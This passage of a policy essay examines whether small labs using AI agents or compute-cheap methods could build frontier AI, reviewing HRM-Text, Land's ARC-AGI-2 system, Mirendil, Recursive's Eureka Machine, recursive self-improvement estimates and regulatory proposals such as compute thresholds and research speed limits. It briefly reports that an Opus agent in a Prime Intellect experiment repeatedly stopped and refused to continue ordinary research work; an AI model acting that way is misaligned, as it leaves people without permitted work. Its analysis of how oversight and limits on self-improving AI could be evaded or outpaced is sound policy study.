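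These results come from the developer, but its own comparisons show that about three-quarters of the improvement came from changes that also work with an ordinary transformer. With the same training compute, an ordinary transformer scored 48.4 per cent on school mathematics. It reached 75.1 per cent when the team trained it to predict only the answers, not the questions, and let it read each whole question at once. The brain-inspired design added another 9.4 points.

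The training data also helped. Wang and colleagues trained their model on collections of questions and answers instead of raw web pages, and larger language models had written some of this material. The $1,472 doesn't include the cost of training those larger models. Success on puzzles didn't carry over reliably to language. When Wang and colleagues built a TRM-style model with one billion parameters, its training became unstable and it scored only 67.6 per cent on school mathematics.

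HRM-Text is still the most relevant of these results for Byrnes's argument, because it suggests that training a fairly capable small language model can now cost a few thousand dollars. But it was compared with models of up to seven billion parameters, which are far below the frontier. None of these experiments tested whether a cheap model could learn an unfamiliar field by itself, carry out a long research project or design a better successor.

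### One person and three frontier models

In February 2026 an independent researcher, Land, had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2. His paper, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), reported that his system solved 72.9 per cent of the hidden tasks. The next-best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2 per cent.

Land's program uses existing commercial models instead of one he trained himself. It sends each puzzle to them and collects up to 29 attempts: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model reads the puzzle as text, in some it views it as a picture, and in others it writes a program to solve it. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and choose the two most likely answers. They can choose an answer that only one attempt produced, which matters because most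 attempts often make the same mistake on the hardest puzzles.

| System | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, hidden tasks | 27 million parameters | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, developer's figures | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| BDH-CQ, public tasks | 150 million parameters | 29.5% | not tested |
| Land's system, hidden tasks | three frontier models | 94.5% | 72.9% |

Land's result is good evidence that one person can get more out of frontier models than their makers had, but it is no evidence for a low-compute method. His system cost $38.99 per task, about twenty times as much as a single run of GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9 per cent. It also depended on three companies, any of which could have cut off his access. Land noted that by the time he published, newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

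### If ten chips were enough

If Byrnes is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train a superintelligence once the method became known. He considers it hopeless to regulate people who experiment with small models. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their alternatives as safer.

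Concentrated development would help only if one group or consortium were far ahead, kept the algorithm secret and spent its lead on testing. Byrnes thinks this could slow the transition by months at best. He would prefer that researchers work out how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone knows how to build it. He doesn't want a careful group to race for the method, as the Singularity Institute once planned to do, because he considers inventing it part of the problem.

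The small puzzle-solving models give some idea of how quickly a method that needs little compute can spread. Sapient published HRM in June 2025, and by October Jolicoeur-Martineau had beaten its score with a network about a quarter of the size. A careful group with a general method that needed little compute would need the kind of secrecy Dai warned about in 2004 to keep its lead.

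## 2026: Small companies with AI agents as researchers

Even if nobody finds a method that needs little compute, building a strong model may soon take far fewer people. Pretraining used to require specialists in data, chips and network design, and many of the best worked for frontier developers. In 2026 some start-ups began giving much of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next.

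### The new research companies

Journalists call these and similar start-ups "neolabs", meaning companies that put research ahead of early sales. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cited a count by The Economist in October 2026 of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code. The funding averages nearly $800 million each, though a few very large rounds probably account for much of the total.

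Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the most ambitious aim. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It says it will advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. According to Singh, it raised $1 billion within four months and has now raised $8 billion, including a $5 billion investment from Nvidia.

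SSI's plan resembles the Singularity Institute's plan from the 2000s, in which a careful group aims straight for superintelligence and gets there first. Yudkowsky thought $100 million would be hard to raise, and SSI has eighty times that. But Karnofsky's complaint about the Institute also applies to SSI, which has no product and few publications, and so gives outsiders little evidence of how careful or capable it is.

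In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI was less short of compute than it seemed. Larger companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their lead in research compute is smaller than their lead in budget. He also said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. If SSI does that, it will be less like the Institute, which had expected to launch a finished system.

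Other neolabs have different aims. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service for customising models. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, has worked on a design that would limit what an AI can do and make its reasoning easier to follow. Yudkowsky's old objection to limited AI also applies to this design, because other groups could still build systems without the limits.

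### One researcher and a coding model

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 and founded Mirendil. At Anthropic, Neyshabur had co-led a team that wanted to build an AI scientist, and Mehta had started an effort to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). In October 2026 Mirendil announced a programming model, Mirendil-Base, in a post titled "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team". One researcher, working with agents, had pretrained the model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute.

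凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the researcher and the agents began with an empty code repository. They used general-purpose software libraries and looked at popular open projects as examples, but did not use an existing pretraining framework. Agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed errors. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and intervened when necessary. The article also says that the $10 million covered the agents' running costs, data processing and all the research experiments. The figure is therefore more complete than the $294,000 DeepSeek gave for R1, although it excludes salaries.

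Mirendil says it trained the model only on public code, web pages and datasets, without distillation or synthetic data (text that an AI writes for training). But by 2026 AI had written a good deal of public code, so the model probably still learned something from other developers' models.

At $3 per hour, $10 million buys 3.3 million H100-hours, or about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly the size of the Ripple run and about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The final run must have used less, because the money also paid for experiments and agents.

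*硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that the company tested how well Mirendil-Base predicts code in seven repositories not used in its training. The test measured loss, as in the scaling laws, so lower is better. Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, behind the large Chinese model Kimi K3 with 0.193. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron did worse.

Under the 2020 scaling law, a model whose loss is 15 per cent higher than Kimi K3's would need about 16 times the compute to match it. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI fitted the law to general text and much smaller models.

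The comparison also favours Mirendil-Base. Post-training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting text, as 凤凰网 points out, and Kimi K3 had been through it while Mirendil-Base had not. Mirendil-Base also specialises in code, whereas several of its rivals are general models. The test measured only prediction, and a model that predicts the next line of a program well can still be bad at finding a fault, planning a change or working unsupervised for hours.

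Mirendil then gave the model a short round of post-training and named it Fern. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reports that Fern can take in 10 million tokens at once, or nearly half a million lines of code. The company had tested this ability on one standard benchmark and promised fuller results later. On 13 November, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as coming soon, so few outsiders could have checked how well it works.

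### What one researcher saves

Suppose the project would once have needed fifty people, each paid $350,000 a year, about what a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI. Paying them for three and a half months would cost $5.1 million, compared with about $100,000 for one person. Agents would therefore have cut the total cost by a third, from about $15 million to $10 million. By comparison, even the lowest of the main estimates of algorithmic progress implies that the compute bill falls by two-thirds each year.

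The larger gain is that a founder no longer has to recruit fifty specialists. But those specialists could also have noticed mistakes, objected to the project or warned outsiders. Dai worried that a small secret team can't trust its own checks, and one person working with many copies of the same model has even fewer independent reviewers.

The one researcher worked at Mirendil, whose staff of about 20 came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and knew how frontier developers train models. The project therefore doesn't show how well a capable programmer without that background would have done with the same agents and the same $10 million.

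Another start-up claims to need even less money. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with a fiftieth of the compute, which cost about $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, and says the resulting model predicted text better than every publicly available base model. If this is right, better methods saved Magic far more than agents saved Mirendil. But like Mirendil, Magic measured text prediction, and it compared its models only with open ones. Frontier developers may have unpublished methods that are just as efficient.

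### A billion dollars more

On 12 November, Mirendil (2026) announced that it had raised another $1 billion in a round led by the investment firms Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital, with Google also investing. Five months earlier, it had raised $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to Rojas (2026) in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. Mirendil did not give a new valuation, but MoveTheNeedle.news cites a Wall Street Journal report of $5 billion.

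The new money would pay for a hundred projects like Mirendil-Base. If Mirendil instead spent it all on one training run, at $3 per H100-hour, it would get 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The company could barely afford a run on the scale of 2025's frontier models, and would have nothing left for experiments or staff.

Mirendil is already training two larger models. In October, training was 80 per cent complete for one with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, and 19 per cent complete for one with between 2 and 10 trillion. The $10 million figure was for the smallest of the three models, and Mirendil has not said what the other two will cost. It evidently still expects to need much larger runs to reach the frontier.

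Mirendil also plans to sell its way of working as a product, Lor, which lets a customer run hundreds of agents that write code and carry out experiments for days at a time. The company says it wants to put frontier AI research "within reach of every scientist and engineer". If Lor works as well for customers as Mirendil says it does for its own staff, many more groups could attempt a dangerous step. But they would be working through Mirendil's service, so the company could see what they were doing and stop serving them.

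### Flint and the Eureka Machine

Recursive, the start-up behind the laptop model Flint, let its agents make more of the decisions. Its Eureka Machine proposes research ideas, implements and tests them, and chooses what to try next, without constant human supervision. A small team used it to build Flint from scratch in less than four months, according to Infobae.

The system started from a design with 35 billion parameters and tried many variations. It settled on 40 billion, of which only 2.5 billion are active for each token, because it predicted that this would give the best balance between speed and programming skill. To save memory, it stored each number in the model's output layer in only 4 bits, which few developers do. It also wrote fast code for running Flint on Apple's and Nvidia's chips.

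A model with so few active parameters is cheap to train. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, applied to the active parameters. That is about half as much as GPT-3 took, and would cost roughly $310,000 on rented H100s. Recursive must also have paid for all the variations that Eureka Machine tried and rejected.

Recursive reported scores of 74.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 54.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, two tests of practical programming. It also reported 89.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro v2, which is surprisingly high because the original SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. The company measured all three scores itself. Wired reporters tried the model for several days and got it to write a to-do list program, a tool for collecting data from websites and a simple web page. These tasks are useful but far easier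 than AI research.

Anyone can test how good Flint is, because its weights are public, but it is harder for outsiders to check how much of the work Eureka Machine did. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every part of the process. Menow's *Flint, une IA de programmation conçue avec l'aide d'autres agents* says that a human team was still involved in the project, and that it would be wrong to describe Flint as the work of an AI alone.

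Flint does not meet Socher's standard for recursive self-improvement. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, he says an AI must automatically find its own weaknesses, redesign itself and test the result. Asking one AI to improve another does not count. Eureka Machine made a different model rather than redesigning itself, and Recursive still describes the full loop as a goal. Socher says people will be able to interrupt the process, and he dismisses fears of losing control as closer to science fiction than to a real risk.

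The Decoder reports that Recursive is valued at $4.65 billion. According to Amazon, Recursive has since signed a multi-year, $410 million deal with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the two companies plan to develop infrastructure for automated AI research together. At $3 an hour per GPU, $410 million would rent about 15,600 H100s for a year.

### Whose agents do the work

Mirendil-Base was Mirendil's first model, so the agents that built it must have run on models from other developers. Neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 names those models, and Infobae doesn't say which language model Eureka Machine uses. The choice of model affects how independent the companies are, because a group can run open weights on its own chips without anyone's permission, but if it pays for access to a closed model, it depends on a company that may be its competitor.

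Anthropic and other large developers forbid customers from using their models to build competing products or services. Anthropic has called this standard practice, according to vc.ru's *Стартап Mirendil, разрабатывающий ИИ-инструменты, которые ускоряют создание других ИИ-моделей, привлёк $200 млн*. A small company that ignored such a rule could suddenly lose access to the AI agents that do its research. Mirendil expects its own models to help develop their successors, which would make it less dependent on other developers' models, but its agents might then be weaker than the best ones on the market.

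The companies also depend on others for chips. In August 2026 Mirendil agreed to train models on Google's chips, and it also gets hardware from Nvidia, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Google thus invests in Mirendil, supplies it with chips and is itself a frontier developer. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Mirendil and Recursive. A supplier or investor could notice a sudden breakthrough and might be able to stop it, but it also profits when the company succeeds.

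Two experiments with known models give a better idea of what agents can do on a small budget. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI research, had two agents, one of them running on Anthropic's Opus, compete with people to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs on Nvidia H200 chips, which took 14,000 chip-hours and would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour. The Opus agent got down to 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

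The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ones and needed people's earlier records to keep improving. Opus also repeatedly stopped working and refused to continue. Most of the work that Recursive described for Flint was also the kind these agents did well, such as trying many versions of a known design. That work can make a model much cheaper, but Byrnes's scenario requires a new kind of method.

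In *ImportAI 449*, Clark described PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a small pretrained model and ten hours on one H100, which costs about $30. The agent has to build the whole post-training process and improve the model's score on a given test, without training on the test's answers. Agents from the leading developers could do this, but not as well as people. This was an early result from 2026, and better models have appeared since.

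The largest developers also use agents for their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. 凤凰网 reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added in May.

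Mirendil's 99 per cent is higher, but its agents started with an empty repository, which is easier than changing a large system that thousands of people rely on. The share of code is also a poor measure of research progress, because the remaining decisions may be the hardest part. Frontier developers can use their newest models before anyone else and run far more copies. Even if agents make every researcher ten times as productive, a company with 20 researchers does not catch up with one that has a thousand.

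### Researchers without chips

Whether agents can make up for a lack of chips depends on how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is the labour of people and agents, and C is the compute available for experiments. Labour and compute have equal weight. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. If it is above 1, they can keep making progress by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one.

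With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If compute stays at 1, output is 1/(0.5/L + 0.5), which approaches but never reaches 2 as L grows. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
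| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Since nobody can measure research output directly, they looked at how the companies responded to prices. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the most research for its money should use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5.

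Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. At that value, 100 times the labour on the same chips gives about 35 times the output. For their second estimate, they assumed that only experiments near the size of the largest current models are useful. Such experiments now need much more compute, so a company with more chips may still not be able to run more of them. This gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

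The two estimates cover the same companies and years, but differ because Whitfill and Wu used a different definition of a useful experiment for each. This is close to Josephson's question of whether researchers can recognise good methods in small runs. The data cover only four companies and ordinary price changes, so we can't learn much from either estimate about a company that suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers.

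Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Mirendil itself says that once agents do most of the practical work, compute, data and the researcher's judgement become the bottleneck. METR found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, which is compatible with both values of σ in the table's outer columns. If σ = 0.5, doubling is the most that extra labour can achieve on fixed compute, whereas if σ = 2, doubling takes only 3.3 times the labour and much faster progress could follow. If research at a developer sped up fivefold without a comparable increase in chips, that would be strong evidence against σ = 0.5.

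A high elasticity gives a small group only limited help in competing with a leader, because agents also run on chips. A group with a hundredth of the leader's chips and equally good software can run a hundredth as many agents and experiments. Once people do little of the work, its output in this formula is a hundredth of the leader's, whatever σ is. The leader's advantage would be smaller if many of its agents duplicated one another's work.

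Elasticity starts to matter if the group finds something new. Suppose it discovers how to run its agents at a hundredth of the cost, while experiments cost the same as before. It would then have as much labour as the leader but still a hundredth of the leader's compute for experiments. With σ = 2, its output would rise to 30 per cent of the leader's, and a second discovery of the same kind might put it ahead. With σ = 0.5, its output would rise to only 2 per cent of the leader's.

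If labour can't replace compute, controlling large clusters would restrain small companies as well, however good their agents are. If labour can replace compute, a company with a few thousand chips and a better method could become dangerous, and a policy of concentrated development would have to cover it too.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

To start an intelligence explosion, even a group with excellent agents needs each improvement to make research productive enough to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 9 per cent more productive, which is still less than the 15 per cent needed.

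At those rates, each point takes about 5.5 per cent longer than the last. After ten points, the next one takes 1.7 times as long as the first, compared with four times as long without any help from AI. So at the current rate, AI delays the slowdown but does not prevent it. If the gain rose to 20 per cent per point, progress would speed up, and after ten points the next would take about two-thirds as long as the first.

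The 9 per cent comes from AI engineers' own accounts of their tools, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Those tools were much weaker than the agents of 2026. The gain also seemed to be rising, so the loop could pass the threshold later even if it had not by September.

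A start-up's research can speed up without a self-improvement loop of its own. If Mirendil's researcher is twice as productive next year because another company has released a better model, the improvement comes from that company's research and chips. Mirendil would have its own loop only if Fern or a later Mirendil model improved the company's research enough to produce the next advance. Mirendil does not claim to have reached that point, and says it is closer than before to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement but has not yet achieved it.

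## 2023–2026: Rules for the largest developers and the groups below them

Mirendil's researcher trained a strong programming model for less than $10 million, but most laws on advanced AI are written for developers that spend far more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

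### Why regulators count compute

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators can use training compute as a substitute. A developer can calculate the compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, and the company that owns the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the data or the design. Cheating is hard because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

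Heim and Koessler still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute is correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with danger, but each correlation is imperfect. They would therefore use a compute threshold only as an initial filter. Developers would have to test any model above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, criticized the use of compute thresholds altogether in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The paper takes up an old dispute in computer science about whether bigger is always better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which adds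 nothing to its training compute. Distillation and fine-tuning also produce strong models with little compute, as the university copies of o1's reasoning showed.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for testing. If a large model turns out to be harmless, it passes the tests and regulators can drop the extra precautions. But nobody tests models below the threshold, so the filter misses small models that turn out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler leave those partly to other laws. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust, whereas Byrnes expects it to weaken suddenly.

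In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, partly because he too worried that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, relies on a compute threshold.

### What $10 million buys

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Cost of a run at the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
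| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | no threshold | $21 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million, for the strictest duties | $210 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | $210 million |

The last column assumes that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. On those assumptions, $10 million buys 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one.

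Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations would cost only $7 million. They assumed that renting a chip costs $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic, and their estimate also implies that each chip works nearly twice as fast. At that price, $10 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the European rules for systemic risk would apply. A $10 million budget can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the rent and how well the developer uses its chips.

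Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, $10 million would buy enough to reach the European threshold in a little over two years, even on the less favourable assumptions, and the American one in about nine. Better methods cut costs faster. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a $10 million run could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP in under three years, while using a twentieth of the compute at which the American laws apply.

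A fixed threshold also covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them would exceed 10^26. Regulators will have to raise the threshold if they want to supervise only the leaders, or lower it if they are worried about a particular level of capability. Heim and Koessler saw good reasons for either change.

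Revenue thresholds miss companies that have a lot of funding but no sales. Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion and has no product. If it spent half of that on one training run, it would use about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, 19 times the American threshold. But without revenue, it would have only the basic duties under SB 53, such as reporting serious incidents, and would not have to publish the safety framework required of companies with large sales.

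A spending threshold would help. Anthropic proposed one in June 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The proposed rules would cover developers of very large models only if they had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, sets a much higher bar for its strictest supervision. A company would need both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

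Lawmakers must also decide which compute to count. The European Act's introductory text includes all the compute used to make a model more capable, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and thousands of people may fine-tune the same model. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Neither method is much use for assessing a group that starts from open weights, since the training that doubled s1's score on a mathematics contest would hardly change either total.

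### A wait before the next model

In late 2026, people inside and outside the leading developers proposed ways to slow down the whole frontier. Amodei (2026) published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, after a first part in September. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

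Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, with an exception for safety work. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

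Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A control rod lowers k, the number of further fissions that each fission causes. A waiting period is more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it makes each round of improvement take longer without changing how many further improvements each one causes. It can therefore slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

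Chan and colleagues' example suggests how much a wait might slow an intelligence explosion. AI software doubles in quality nine times in about 17 months, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months and the last about 16 days. If each doubling needed a new model and nothing useful happened during the wait, a 90-day wait would stretch the 17 months to about 44, and a 14-day wait would stretch them to about 21. The true delays would probably be shorter, since a developer can keep working with its older models. The wait slows later doublings proportionally more. A 90-day wait makes the first take about two-thirds longer and the last more than six times as long.

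Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check both, but the AI newsletter thezvi reports that the developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

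The rule would cover new frontier models, so a small company with a weaker model would not have to wait. If the developer sold access to its new model during the waiting period, a start-up could use it for AI research before the developer's own researchers could. To prevent this, the law would have to cover customers too or delay the sale.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on the result of training. He wants developers to agree not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the loss used in scaling laws.

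Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, measured on code the models had not seen in training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large advances in hacking and mathematics, and at about 0.76 a model began to answer open mathematical questions. If these are natural logarithms, a model's typical probability for the right token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he can't say which. He didn't propose a first limit or a starting date.

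A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it applies equally to expensive and cheap models. If a start-up found a way to match OpenAI's best base model for $10 million, the American compute thresholds would not cover its model, but a perplexity limit would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a related point from a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, who said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

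However, scores can be compared only if developers test their models on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Mirendil-Base scored 0.222 on Mirendil's own selection of code, so its score doesn't show that it is far ahead of OpenAI's best model. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base can be compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens.

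More seriously, perplexity measures only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between those models. It would also miss much of what a small group can do with open weights, since such a group works mainly on the later stages of training.

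The limit would bind only the developers that agreed to it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rival companies and developers of open-weight models would accept one. A group training in private could measure its model's perplexity in an afternoon, but nobody else would know the result.

### Moving chips away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting what companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen published it on 17 November for the AI Futures Project, which had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Each company would log every job on its chips and separate the work that makes AI more capable from everything else. It would publish the share of its computing used for each, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

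In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its chips used to develop more capable AI from 64 per cent to about 20, and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use that time to agree on more durable rules.

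The proposal covers AI companies in general, and an appendix describes how to limit it to those at the frontier. That limit would reduce a small group's disadvantage but not remove it. For example, a small group might have a hundredth of a leader's chips and use all of them for research. If the leader cuts its research share from 64 per cent to 15 per cent, its advantage in research compute falls from 64-fold to 15-fold.

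The exemption could also be a loophole for the largest developers. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside compute among the forms of cheating that worry them most. A company that had reached its cap could pay an exempt start-up to run experiments on the start-up's chips and use the results. Large developers already have close ties to small ones, as Google has to Mirendil. Auditors would have to count research that small companies do for large ones, even if the small companies were otherwise exempt.

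### How much others gain from a pause

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is a large part of such a lead, but it matters much less to a small group, which is further behind. If the leader stopped completely for 90 days while the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the gap between the leader and a group with a hundredth of its compute would shrink from 100-fold to 76-fold. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the gap would still be 64-fold.

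Short pauses therefore mainly help close rivals, but small groups can build on those rivals' models. In 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders paused for four months and open-weight developers kept up their pace, anyone could then download a model as good as the leaders' best. The followers would probably slow down too, since they learn from the leaders through distillation and published hints. Still, whether a pause helps small groups depends more on how the law treats companies that publish open weights than on how it treats the small groups themselves.

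Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next country to catch up within a couple of years. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude instead that a halt has to cover every country.

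### Limits that reach small groups

Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. At $3 per chip-hour, a run at the upper limit costs about $2.1 million, and a run at the lower one costs about $21,000. A $10 million run would therefore be almost five times the size at which the ban begins. By their figures, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have stopped it too.

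Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that training spread over many sites may weaken rules that depend on large clusters.

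The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because better methods make every compute limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, in about two and a half years a single H100 will be able to do what sixteen do today. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. A sudden advance would give less warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method unlike deep learning might need far less compute than anything in use today.

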